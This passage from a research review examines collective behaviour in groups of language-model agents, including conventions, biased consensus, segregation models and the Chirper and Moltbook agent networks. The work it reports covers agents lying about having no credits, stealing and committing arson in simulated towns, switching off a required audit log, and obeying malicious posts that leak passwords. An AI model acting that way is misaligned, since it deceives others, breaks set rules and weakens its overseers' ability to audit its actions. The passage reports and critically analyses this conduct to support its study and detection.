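The favoured letter was also harder to dislodge. Flint Ashery and colleagues let a group settle on one letter, then added agents that always played the other. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent can overturn a convention. Among the language models, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

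### The effect of group size

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) replaced the letters with pairs of words that carry social meaning. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 histories. The researchers recorded each model's word probabilities for every history and ran most of their simulations from these stored values, which allowed them to study very large groups. Simulations that called the model at every step gave closely matching results.

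In groups of 24, interaction changed individual preferences in different ways. With both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, it **amplified** a preference for "Mexican" over "American". It **created** a preference for "African" over "White" in agents that had none. It **overturned** a preference for "straight" over "gay", so that groups tended to settle on the word their members initially liked less. The direction also depended on the model. Single agents had nearly the same attitude to "her" and "his" in all four models tested, but groups run on Qwen and Phi converged on "her" and those run on GPT-4o and Llama on "his". (A word that wins a matching game is weak evidence of how a model would treat the people it describes.)

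Larger groups were more predictable. As the researchers enlarged groups of GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63 to 72, 98 and then 100 per cent. A few lucky matches can decide the outcome in a small group before the model's reactions to different histories have much influence, but luck averages out as the group grows. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for "short" and "tall" with Llama, to about 10,000, for "Black" and "White" with Qwen.

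Flint and colleagues describe very large groups with an equation. If $s_h$ is the share of agents whose memory contains history $h$, its rate of change is

$$s_h' = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b \to h)\, s_a s_b \; - \; s_h.$$

The sum counts agents that acquire history $h$, where $P(a,b \to h)$ is the probability that an agent with history $a$ ends up with history $h$ after meeting one with history $b$. The last term counts agents that lose history $h$ because a new encounter changes their memory. For most pairs of words, the equation has two resting points, one for agreement on each word. Sometimes only one is stable, and any small disturbance pushes the group away from the other. Where both are stable, a group that starts with empty memories settles on the favoured word.

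A pilot run with only a few agents can therefore be misleading. Groups of Llama agents switched from "straight" to "gay" only when they had at least six members, so a test with two agents would have missed the reversal. Each group consisted of copies of a single model, which is common in research but less common on live platforms.

### Conformity and a gender-biased consensus

Conformity can also turn a slight individual bias into near-unanimity. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) studied agents that debate a decision without role-playing as people. In one task, the agents assigned jobs such as arranging security or ordering food to either Jane or John. After each round, every agent saw the others' choices and could change its own.

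Okawa borrowed a model that physicists use for magnets. Let $m$ be the group's average answer, from −1 if everyone picks one option to +1 if everyone picks the other. In a simplified form,

$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{J m_t + h}{T}\right),$$

where $J$ is the strength of conformity, $h$ is the agents' own bias and $T$ is the amount of randomness in their answers. Researchers can adjust $T$ through the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more or less random. The group begins to amplify small biases dramatically when $J/T$ exceeds 1.

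With $J = 1$, a slight bias of $h = 0.1$ and much randomness ($T = 2$), a lone agent picks the favoured option 52.5 per cent of the time, and the group settles at 55 per cent. With the same $J$ and $h$ but little randomness ($T = 0.5$), a lone agent picks it 60 per cent of the time. The group also starts at 60 per cent, then moves to 77, 93 and 98 per cent in the next three rounds. The individual bias hardly changes between the two cases, but the group's outcome goes from a nearly even split to near-unanimity.

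Physicists call such a change a phase transition. It is abrupt only in very large groups. In debates among a handful of agents, Okawa found the smoother change that the theory predicts for small groups. Llama agents reached near-complete agreement on the gender task within a few rounds at low temperatures, but not at high ones. Mixing GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek agents weakened the consensus. The final value of $m$ ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in single-model groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups.

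Some results measure agreement more directly than bias. The main charts show the size of $m$ without its sign, so groups that chose Jane in half the debates and John in the other half would score the same as groups that always chose John. The explanation also fits some models better than others. When Okawa estimated conformity from the debates on the gender task, the values for the GPT models were negative, meaning that these models tended to move away from the others' answers. The theory would not predict amplification in such a group.

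### Segregation without prejudice

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known example of a group outcome that nobody intends. In his model, two kinds of people live on a grid, and each moves to a random empty square if too few neighbours are of the same kind. Neighbourhoods become strongly segregated even when everyone would be content as a local minority. In the usual version of the model, this happens once people want more than about a third of their neighbours to be like them.

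Cheng, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Observing Micromotives and Macrobehavior of Large Language Models*, set the residents' preferences with language models. They described a neighbourhood to a model that was playing, say, an old or a young resident, and asked it to rate both moving and staying. With $y$ for the average rating for moving and $n$ for staying, they calculated

$$\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+e^{n}}$$

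and used the result as the share of similar neighbours that a resident needs in order to stay. The simulated town became segregated with every model, including those with low bias scores. Cheng and colleagues conclude that removing bias from models may not be enough to prevent segregation if many people follow their advice.

The formula produces much of this result by itself. A model with no preference between moving and staying rates them equally, which sets the threshold at 0.5. In Cheng and colleagues' test of the classic version, a threshold of 0.5 raised the average share of similar neighbours from 51 to 87 per cent. Such a model would therefore appear to cause strong segregation. The prompt also restricted the models to considering only the neighbours' group, which rules out the reasons most people have for moving house.

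Cheng and colleagues then varied how many residents followed GPT-4o's advice, and found that segregation began to rise once about 40 per cent did so. The other residents moved at random, unlike real people, so this figure cannot be applied to a real town. The study is a useful reminder of Schelling's argument, but it adds little evidence about language models.

### Do the agents already know the experiment?

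Language models are trained on a great deal of social science. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that agents in the naming game may reproduce a result from their training data instead of discovering a convention, and an observer would see the same behaviour in both cases.

Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules of the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory. Most models recognised a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice, and said that a player should repeat a successful move. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also make the simpler objection that the program itself cuts an agent's list of options down to the matching word after a success, which makes later agreement on that word trivial.

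Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the update rule is a standard part of the naming game and treats all words alike. They also asked the models whether they faced one opponent or a population, and every reply was "one opponent". If each agent kept the first letter that worked, as the models recommend, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. If agents were following a remembered script, a committed minority could not overturn an established convention.

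The reply is only partly convincing on convergence. An agent can help produce a consensus without any knowledge of populations, just by keeping what works and copying its partner after a failure. A model could easily have learned that rule from descriptions of coordination games, and Llama 3.1 70B followed it almost perfectly. The group's convergence is therefore unsurprising, whether or not we call it emergent.

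Collective bias is much harder to explain this way. No textbook gives M an advantage over Q, and the favoured option differs between models. An update rule that treats all words alike cannot produce a preference for one of them either. In the group-size study, the bias appeared even though agents could choose either word at every encounter.

REFLEX provides some indirect evidence on the same question. Zheng and colleagues gave GLM-5.3's agents the model's own prediction of the result, which should have helped if knowing a result were enough to reproduce it. The simulation score rose only from 0.453 to 0.520, and the gain was not statistically significant.

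Knowledge of the literature affects people too. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that game theory predicts. But researchers can recruit people who have never taken economics, whereas nearly every capable model was trained on economics textbooks.

### Stricter designs

Recognition matters more in experiments where the theory specifies the outcome. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, propose six requirements for simulations of human groups, whose initials form the name:

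- **Profile:** agents differ in background and character.
- **Interaction:** they respond to each other, not to figures supplied by the researcher.
- **Memory:** they carry experience from one step to the next.
- **Minimal control:** the prompt doesn't tell them to show the behaviour under study.
- **Unawareness:** they can't tell what the experiment is testing.
- **Realism:** researchers compare the results with data about people, not only with a theory.

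Only three of the 34 published studies that Zhou and colleagues could assess met all six criteria. One was the town of 25 agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Five leading models identified an experiment's purpose in 47.6 per cent of cases when shown only the agents' instructions.

Zhou and colleagues then repeated five experiments with stricter designs.

| Experiment | Main change | Original design | Stricter design |
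|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% of agents believed it | 33% believed it |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents inferred relationships from conversation | 61% of groups were "balanced" | 34% were balanced |
| A message passed along a chain | Removed an instruction to be accurate | Most of the meaning survived | Meaning faded faster |
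| Following the majority | A discussion replaced a count of others' answers | Agents often switched | Fewer switched, and in some settings the effect vanished |
| Growth of a friendship network | Conversations replaced a list of friend counts | Poor fit to the expected pattern ($R^2 = 0.56$) | Good fit ($R^2 = 0.93$), closer to data from Twitter |

The friends-and-enemies experiment gives the clearest evidence of leakage. It tests Heider's balance theory, which holds, for example, that the enemy of an enemy tends to be a friend. When the prompt listed everyone's relationships, agents often named the theory in their reasoning and followed it. Hiding the purpose of the experiment reduced balance more than any other change that Zhou and colleagues tested separately.

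The fake-news result shows how a prompt can determine the finding in advance. Researchers can legitimately tell agents to be biased if they want to know how misinformation spreads among biased people, but it is a mistake to report that bias as something the agents developed by themselves.

Zhou and colleagues write that many collective effects vanish or reverse under their principles, but most only weakened. For example, a third of the agents still believed the fake news. Some of the redesigns also changed more than the principle at issue. An agent that has to work out the majority view from a discussion has less certain information than one that reads a count, so it might follow the majority less even if it never recognised the experiment. The friendship network came closer to human data under the stricter design, so better methods do not always make collective effects disappear.

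Zhou and colleagues did not assess the naming game. It would fail their principle on profiles because its agents are identical, and it would probably fail the one on unawareness too. But Zhou and colleagues apply their principles to claims about human society and accept simpler simulations for studying mechanisms. By that standard, collective bias is still a valid finding about language models, but nobody has yet shown that human groups develop the same kind of bias.

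### Which claims can a simulated group support?

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that the limit should be set by how much a question depends on differences between people. They reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked whether the agents varied enough. Most of those that did check found that the agents varied less than people do.

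A simulation whose agents vary too little can get the group's behavior badly wrong even when the average agent is exactly right. In an example the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave in 1978, 100 people are in a square, and each will join a riot once enough others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. If every simulated agent instead had the average threshold, 49.5, nobody would start, and the simulation would predict no riot.

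When agents vary too little, Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers report only qualitative, group-level patterns. For example, a researcher could report that punishment raises contributions, but not by how much. Wu and colleagues cite a language model version of Schelling's model, in which a collective pattern appears even though the agents are simple and alike.

REFLEX suggests that this limit is still too generous. The direction of an effect is about as qualitative as a finding can be, yet the eight models got it backwards in 21 to 35 per cent of their simulations. Each model's accuracy also varied greatly between experiments, so success on punishment gives little reason to trust the same agents on the spread of a new behaviour. Any claim about what human groups will do, even one only about direction, needs a comparison with human groups in a similar situation.

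Claims about the agents themselves don't require evidence that people would behave the same way. If a developer plans to let a thousand copies of a model make joint decisions, collective bias is a direct concern, and finding no bias in one agent with an empty memory offers little reassurance. The developer has to test agents with the kinds of history they will accumulate, and in groups of the size that will run.

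## What harm have large societies of agents produced?

Most laboratory groups of agents work on one small task for a few rounds, but agents have also spent weeks or months together on two social networks and in a set of simulated towns. There they abused each other, spread scams, stole and set fire to buildings. The records show what the agents did much more clearly than why they did it. A hostile post can come from the agent's persona, the underlying model, the influence of other agents, the rewards built into the environment, or a person's instructions. Unlike a fire in a simulated town, a password leaked on a public network can hurt real people.

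### A year on Chirper

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed Chirper.ai, a network resembling X on which every account is an agent. Each agent starts with a backstory, keeps a memory of its past actions, and repeatedly chooses its next action, such as posting, replying or following another agent. The data cover 32,000 agents and 7 million English posts from April 2023 to May 2024.

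About 31 per cent of the agents posted something toxic at least once, meaning that Google's automatic scorer for abusive language gave a post more than 0.5 out of 1. This is a measure of how widespread toxicity was, not how frequent. The average agent wrote about 220 posts, so if every post had a 1 in 600 chance of being toxic, 31 per cent of agents would still have written at least one. (Some agents were much more toxic than others, so the true share of toxic posts could be higher.)

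Humans were one of the main subjects of the toxic posts. The most alarming hashtag, #KillAllHumans, reached only 91 agents, or 0.3 per cent, while #AIRights reached 1,833. The first agent to use #AIRights had about twice the average number of connections, and the first to use #KillAllHumans had far fewer than average. This may be why #AIRights spread further, but two hashtags are too few to establish that.

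The agents' posts resembled their backstories less and less over time, even though the platform kept the backstory in every prompt. The similarity between agents that followed each other increased about sixfold in a year, including among agents that never had a backstory. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence. But the platform's posts also became easier for detection software to recognise as machine-written during the year, so the agents may have been converging on one style whether or not they followed each other.

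### Polarised but not clustered?

Hashemi and Macy had a language model label posts as liberal, conservative or moderate. They kept the 1,988 agents with a clear leaning (1,678 liberal and 310 conservative) and compared the pattern of follows with published figures for human networks.

Their measure of **polarisation** describes how one-sided each agent's connections are. If $x$ is the share of liberals among the political agents that an agent follows, its score is

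$$p = 2\,|x - 0.5|,$$

which is 0 for an even mix and 1 if everyone is on the same side. The average was 0.78 on Chirper, against 0.33 to 0.42 in human networks.

**Clustering by group**, or assortativity, compares the follows with what chance would produce. With $s$ for the share of follows that connect two agents on the same side, and $c$ for the share we would expect if agents ignored politics,

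$$r = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}.$$

If 80 per cent of follows stay on one side and chance would give 74 per cent, $r$ is (0.80 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or 0.23. It was 0.13 for Chirper and 0.58 for human networks. The agents were therefore about twice as polarised as people by the first measure, but much less divided by $r$.

The sizes of the two groups explain much of this. Liberals made up 84.4 per cent of the agents, so an agent that followed others at random would mostly follow liberals, and the average polarisation would be about 2 × (0.844 − 0.5) = 0.69. Most of the 0.78 could therefore come from the lopsided population, without any agent seeking out its own side. Assortativity subtracts the effect of chance, so it is the better measure of echo chambers. On a third measure, however, follows between the two sides were only 34 per cent of the expected number, compared with 53 per cent in human networks.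 Either the agents avoided the other side to some extent, or the conservatives had few connections of any kind.

The surplus of liberals fits the leaning of the default agent in Taubenfeld and colleagues' debates, but it could also come from the backstories.

### Asking agents to consider the harm

Hashemi and Macy also tested a remedy, which they call Chain of Social Thought. They asked 500 agents that had posted toxic messages whether they would share the same message again. The prompt first told half of them to consider how the post could affect other people's emotions. These agents were 43 per cent less willing to repost.

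This result concerns stated intentions, and Hashemi and Macy acknowledge that they did not observe what the agents posted afterwards. A reminder about other people's feelings makes the expected answer obvious. The figure is also relative, so a fall from 70 to 40 per cent and a fall from 7 to 4 per cent both count as reductions of 43 per cent, but only the first would make much difference to a network. A better test would add the reminder to every posting decision for some weeks and also count harmless posts, since the reminder might make agents reluctant to post anything.

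Personas are the best-supported of the possible causes of harm on Chirper. Hashemi and Macy trained a classifier to tell whether an agent was mostly positive or mostly negative about humans, using equal numbers of each. It was right 83.1 per cent of the time from the agent's backstory alone, and 85.3 per cent when information about the agent's neighbours was added. For political leaning, accuracy rose from 63.1 to 68.0 per cent. Part of these gains may reflect whom the agents chose to follow rather than their neighbours' influence. The study did not compare different models or vary the platform's rewards, so the contribution of either is unknown.

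### How much of Moltbook was harmful?

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site meant only for agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents typically reach it through OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. OpenClaw can give a model access to files and let it run commands. The owner writes files that set the agent's personality and rules. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. The concern is harm rather than fidelity, since these agents don't stand in for particular people. An agent that obeys a malicious post could expose its owner's computer.

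The AI security firm 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, had a language model classify 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days. It labelled 18.28 per cent as harmful:

| Label | Share of posts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 12.88% | False authority, invented urgency |
| Toxic | 3.70% | Insults, harassment |
| Malicious | 1.48% | Scams, theft of passwords, destructive commands |
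| Harmful, type not given | 0.22% | – |

Manipulation is the largest category and the least reliable. Human reviewers disagreed with the model about it most often, and 10a Labs warns that the label may be too broad. The estimate for toxic and malicious posts, about 5 per cent combined, is more reliable.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28.7 per cent of posts in the first nine days touched on safety. That figure includes ordinary discussion of consciousness and ethics, so it does not measure harm. A narrower search found 15,915 attacks among about 483,000 posts and comments, or 3.3 per cent. Agents complied in 4.9 per cent of their responses to attacks, warned others or reported the attack in 7.5 per cent, and treated it as a philosophical question in 17 per cent.

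A few accounts and operations caused much of the trouble. In a scan for leaked credentials and attempts to extract them, one agent accounted for over 8,000 of 25,376 matches. Zhang and colleagues also found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or near-identical names, in 13.7 per cent of agents. One operation posted the same message about a crypto token 2,411 times under 136 names. 10a Labs identified two spam campaigns, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute.

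*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that messages for one token-trading scheme made up 57.2 per cent of posts in Moltbook's first month and 96 per cent on 9 February. Any percentage of "all posts" is therefore hard to interpret, because classifying these messages as harmless makes the platform look safer, while classifying them as scams makes most posts look harmful.

### Votes that filtered nothing

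Agents on Moltbook hardly used downvotes. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 6.7 million comments over 40 days for *Form Without Function*, and only 1,084 of them, about one in 6,000, had received a downvote. On Reddit, where users bury bad posts by voting them down, downvotes typically make up 10 to 20 per cent of votes.

Zhang and colleagues found an average score of 309 for posts containing attacks and 51 for other posts, and conclude that the platform amplifies hostile content. But four of the attack posts, with scores between about 586,000 and 731,000, probably account for more than half of the points that attack posts received. The highest score amounts to 27 points for every agent in the data. Another agent had published working code for casting many votes at once, so some of these scores may well be fake. It is safer to conclude that votes failed to hold back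 harmful posts than that agents preferred them.

The failure was at least partly due to Moltbook's instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared agents' behaviour before and after each of six changes to the platform's instruction files. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist. Hard limits on posting changed behaviour immediately. The lack of downvotes is therefore weak evidence that the agents approved of what they read.

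### Personas and hostility on Moltbook

Feng and colleagues compared what agents wrote with their profile descriptions. They paired descriptions with other agents' writing at random and used the similarity that only 5 per cent of these pairs exceeded as a threshold. Just 5.8 per cent of real posts and 11 per cent of comments exceeded it, so most agents wrote little that reflected their declared interests. Over an agent's first week, average similarity fell from 0.509 to 0.476, compared with 0.491 for a typical random pair. This looks more like instantiation failure than drift, because the writing bore so little resemblance to the profiles from the start. A profile may also poorly reflect the private files that steer the agent.

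Popularity may have led agents to drift further from their profiles. After their most upvoted post, 71 per cent of 9,214 agents wrote posts that resembled their profiles less than their earlier posts had. Feng and colleagues attribute this to social reward. But similarity was falling over time anyway, and an agent that joined the token craze would appear to abandon its persona regardless of the votes it had received. A comparison with agents of the same age that got no upvotes would help to separate these explanations.

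Hostility also seemed to spread. Under a hostile post, 13.7 per cent of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6 per cent under other posts. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9 per cent of later comments were hostile too, compared with 11.1 per cent when it was not. Some of this may be contagion, but a divisive topic would produce hostile posts and hostile comments even if no agent influenced another. Most hostile comments got no reply, which limited how far a quarrel could grow.

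### Who was really posting?

Suppose a Moltbook account calls for an end to human control. Its owner may have typed the message, since people can post through an agent's account with a simple program. The owner may instead have told the agent to write it, or given the agent a rebellious personality weeks earlier. Or the agent may have picked up the theme from other agents. The post would read the same in every case, but only the last case would be evidence of emergent behaviour.

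10a Labs calls the usual arrangement "delegated agency", in which a person sets the instructions and software carries them out. People were probably closely involved. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, although agents can run at any hour. 10a Labs also cites Ning Li's estimate that people may have influenced a majority of active accounts.

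10a Labs argues that whether a person or an agent wrote a post doesn't matter for security, because a command that steals passwords is equally dangerous either way. That is right for someone deciding whether to connect an agent to Moltbook, but the difference matters a lot to anyone using Moltbook as evidence of what agents do when left alone. People are the most likely cause of the spam campaigns. To explain the rest of the activity, researchers would need the owners' instructions as well as the posts. They would also have to remove the coordinated accounts before measuring how agents influence each other.

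### Crime in simulated towns

The company Emergence AI had more control over its agents. It ran five copies of a town for 15 days, each with ten agents and the same roles, rules and tools. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. It published the results in a blog post, *Emergence World*, and in a longer paper of the same name by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026).

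| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed false claims of having no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (after about 4 days) | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (within 7 days) | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 7 |

The crimes are punches, thefts and arson. For the mixed town, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes, not 352. The last column counts messages in which an agent begged for credits, the town's currency, although it had some, according to the records. The Claude town had no crimes but had the most lies of this kind, though a lie sent to five agents counts five times.

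Fortune (2026) reported that Grok's town ended in 183 crimes and extinction. The crimes did not kill agents directly, because an agent died only if it ran out of energy or the others voted to remove it. The Gemini and Grok towns had almost the same crime rate, about 46 crimes a day, but every Gemini agent survived. The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes, but they died because they failed to do what was needed to stay alive.

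### What the towns rewarded

Each agent's energy fell constantly, and recharging it cost credits. Agents started with three credits and could earn more only by presenting their achievements to the others and winning votes. They could also ask for credits or steal them. A single theft took all the victim's credits, up to ten.

Agents also had to maintain their "influence". The prompt listed ways to do so, including writing blog posts, getting proposals accepted, and asserting dominance by punching or intimidating others, though the same passage described violence as a crime. The "conflict mediator" was also instructed to manufacture conflict, by physical confrontation if necessary, and the "intel specialist" to take what it could. Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas.

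The total number of crimes is therefore weak evidence of what agents would do in a setting that didn't reward violence. The model is the most plausible source of the differences between the single-model towns, because the incentives were the same in each and agents with the same role behaved differently. The "risk researcher" broke no rules in the Claude town, but its counterpart in the Grok town broke them in 3.6 per cent of its actions.

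In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown. The third, a conflict mediator, committed three, so neither the model nor an aggressive role was enough to make an agent commit many crimes.

Emergence AI's boldest suggestion is that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. It bases this on the Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves but committed three violations in this town. One Claude agent committed all three. Another agent had burned down its home twice, and it responded by threatening that agent and stealing from it twice. This looks more like retaliation than a change of norms. Nobody burned down a home in the Claude town, so the agent never faced the same provocation there. Interaction clearly mattered, but the evidence doesn't show that the agent would have started treating a peaceful neighbour differently.

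Time probably contributed less to the agents' crimes than the publicity implied. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers think the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. But the Grok town's log records an exchange of punches, a theft and several threats within 90 minutes on the first day.

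### What a few runs can show

Emergence AI says it ran each configuration "several times", without giving a number, and that each town's general character stayed the same while the figures varied. The published results come from one run per town. Each run is closer to one observation than to ten, because the ten agents in a town constantly react to each other, and one early punch could lead to a week of revenge.

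Suppose "several" means three and Grok's town collapsed every time. Even if the true chance of collapse were only 37 per cent, three collapses in a row would happen about one time in twenty ($0.37^3 \approx 0.05$). Ten collapses in ten runs would be much stronger evidence, because the true chance would have to be about 74 per cent or more to produce that result at least as often.

A few runs can show that an outcome is possible, and a difference as large as 683 crimes versus none is unlikely to be luck if it recurred in every run. But so few runs can't give a reliable crime rate or rank the models, and Akkil and colleagues say their results are not a ranking. The researchers also used cheaper versions of each company's models, so the results may not hold for the stronger ones.

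Some simple changes to the same platform could separate the causes. Removing punches from the list of ways to gain influence would show how much violence the reward produced. Swapping the roles among the models in the mixed town would separate the effect of the role from that of the model. To test whether Claude agents pick up bad norms or only retaliate, the company could add one scripted arsonist to an all-Claude town, remove it after a week, and see whether the remaining agents keep stealing from each other.

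## How can harmful collective behaviour be detected?

Researchers can look for collective harm before a run, during it or afterwards. Forecasts made before a run have so far worked only for very simple agents. Monitoring during a run can cover any kind of agent, but it produces many false alarms. Experiments after a run are the best way to find a cause.

### Forecasting a group from single agents

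A group's behaviour depends on how each agent reacts to the others, and a researcher can measure those reactions one agent at a time. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, did this for networks of 1,000 agents that decide whether to share a political post. All the agents ran on a small Mistral model. Each saw the post, the number of accounts it follows and how many of them supported the post, then answered yes or no. The researchers asked every version of this question 200 times to estimate $f(m,k)$, the probability that an agent shares the post when $m$ of its $k$ contacts have done so.

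An agent gets another chance to share each time one more contact does. The probability that it has shared by the time $m$ contacts have is therefore one minus the probability that it declined every time:

$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(1 - f(j,k)\bigr).$$

Suppose an agent shares a post with probability 0.1 after one contact has shared it, 0.2 after two and 0.4 after three. The probability that the agent has shared the post by then is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.57. A standard theory of cascades combines these probabilities with the number of contacts each agent has to predict how far the post will spread.

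The forecasts closely matched full simulations that called the model for every decision, including the share of initial sharers at which a post suddenly took over the network. This is expected because the agents had no memory and were given only the post and the count. But the forecast easily fails if it leaves out the number of contacts. Agents almost never shared a post when 2 of their 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, they shared it with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. When Baumann and Starnini used only the fraction of contacts who had shared, their forecast misjudged the final audience by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points on a network where most agents had three to five contacts and a few had over 100.

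Whether agents shared a post depended most on the post itself when they had few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post supporting gun ownership, the agent shared it too 82 per cent of the time, compared with at most 23 per cent for each of three posts on migration and policing. On a sparse network, the gun ownership post spread from 1.6 per cent of agents to about 73 per cent.

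These measurements took about two million queries per post. Personas, memory and the content of replies would add many more combinations, so the method suits short, repeated decisions such as sharing or voting. Flint and colleagues used the same idea when they ran their naming games from stored probabilities. Single-agent measurements can show which agents to check first, even without a full forecast. On networks where some agents have far more contacts than others, the best-connected agents affect the outcome most.

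A forecast also has to account for group size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) mostly studied groups of 50. It reports that in larger groups, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. Large groups are therefore probably at least as vulnerable.

### Reading strategies before they run

Another approach is to have the model write down its whole strategy in advance. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI describe a strategy for a repeated game in plain language, then translate it into code. A developer can read the description, test the code against chosen opponents and reject the strategy before deploying it among other agents.

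Willis and colleagues collected 9,216 strategies for three games in which players gain individually by harming the group. They requested a collective attitude in half of the prompts and a selfish one in the other half. To see what each strategy did, they ran it through all 5,461 situations that can arise in a seven-round game with three opponents, then played the strategies against each other in groups of up to 256.

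The group tests revealed problems that a small test would have missed. In one game, players harvest a shared resource that can run out. Groups of four using Gemini's strategies did well with any mix of attitudes. But even a group of 64 with only collective strategies scored about 50 per cent on a scale from the worst possible total to the best.

A strategy can also seem harmless when read but fail in a large group. For example, each player might hold back as long as all the others did in the last round, but have a 1 per cent chance of taking too much by mistake. In a group of four, a player sees no mistake among the other three 97 per cent of the time. In a group of 64, this falls to 53 per cent, so restraint would soon break down.

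Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copied the choices of more successful users. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate all three games, and the groups scored only 4 to 23 per cent. Groups of four scored 57 to 91 per cent.

The players had two actions, did not know who the others were and could not talk. Nobody can write out a forum agent's strategy this way, because the agent has to respond to text that doesn't exist yet. Strategy inspection works better for agents that bid, trade or share a limited service.

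### What to record during a run

Four kinds of measurement cover different harms.

| Measurement | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Private probes, such as the ratings in Taubenfeld and colleagues' debates | Changes of attitude that agents don't state openly | Actions that contradict the stated attitude |
| Content classifiers | Insults, scams or leaked passwords in a single message | Harm that builds up from acceptable messages |
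| Labelled logs | Deception or betrayal across several messages | Events too far apart to appear in the same extract |
| Group statistics | Segregation, splits and one-sided consensus | A rare but serious act by one agent |

Filters that check messages one at a time can't find segregation or a biased consensus, because every message may be acceptable on its own. In Okawa's debates, an agent can reasonably suggest that Jane, not John, order the food. But if neither name had an advantage, the chance that 20 separate groups would all give that job to the same person would be about 1 in 500,000. This calculation has to count groups rather than agents, because agents in the same debate copy each other. Similarly, a resident who wants to live near friends breaks no rule, and segregation is visible only on a map of the whole town.

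Acceptable messages can also lead to a clear violation. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026), agents exchanged maintenance and test reports before configuring some software. A rule required them to leave the audit log on, but they switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. In some of these cases, it took several reports together to produce the decision.

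### A town with different values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined labelled logs with group statistics in *Human Values Matter*. They built a town with three factories and 25 residents run on GPT-4o. Each resident started with about eight units of resources and needed about one a day to survive. Workers at a factory shared its output equally, and factories with too few workers were inefficient.

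Every day, each resident wrote a private thought, exchanged short messages with others and chose what to do. Residents could work, explore, pay to create a new resident, give gifts, propose a merger of factories or attack someone. A successful attack removed the victim and gave the attacker all the victim's resources. Richer residents were more likely to win.

The researchers varied ten basic values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence, power, security and tradition. For each value, they wrote one passage endorsing it and another rejecting it, and added one of these to the residents' prompts. To reject benevolence, for example, they told residents to focus on their own advantage and disregard others' well-being. They used two questionnaires to check that the passages shifted the model's answers in the intended direction, and found that they did.

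When all residents rejected benevolence or security, the population soon collapsed. The population stayed small when they endorsed power or stimulation (the pursuit of excitement and novelty). Conformity made little difference. Rejecting tradition produced a brief boom, apparently because residents formed new partnerships more readily. The effects were similar with a Mistral model, and a test of benevolence with 100 residents gave the same result.

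Zhang and colleagues then gave a value to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of residents. Outcomes often changed abruptly between two of these levels. For example, the average population was nearly twice as large when everyone endorsed benevolence as when three quarters did. Exactly where these tipping points lie is uncertain, because each result is the average of only three runs. The main text places the change for rejecting benevolence at about 25 per cent of residents, while the appendix places the changes for benevolence at about 50 per cent.

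Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many residents the town could lose before it headed for collapse. The margin was 19 residents with no added values and 5.4 when half the town rejected benevolence. Rejecting power also reduced the margin, to 11.2, even though endorsing power was harmful too. In one log, residents who rejected power shared equally and opposed any hierarchy, which the researchers think weakened the incentive to expand. A developer who judged the value passages by how kind they sound would probably not have predicted that rejecting power would make the town more vulnerable.

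### Labelling seven behaviours

To find out what the residents were doing, Zhang and colleagues split the logs into three-day windows and had GPT-5 count seven behaviours in each:

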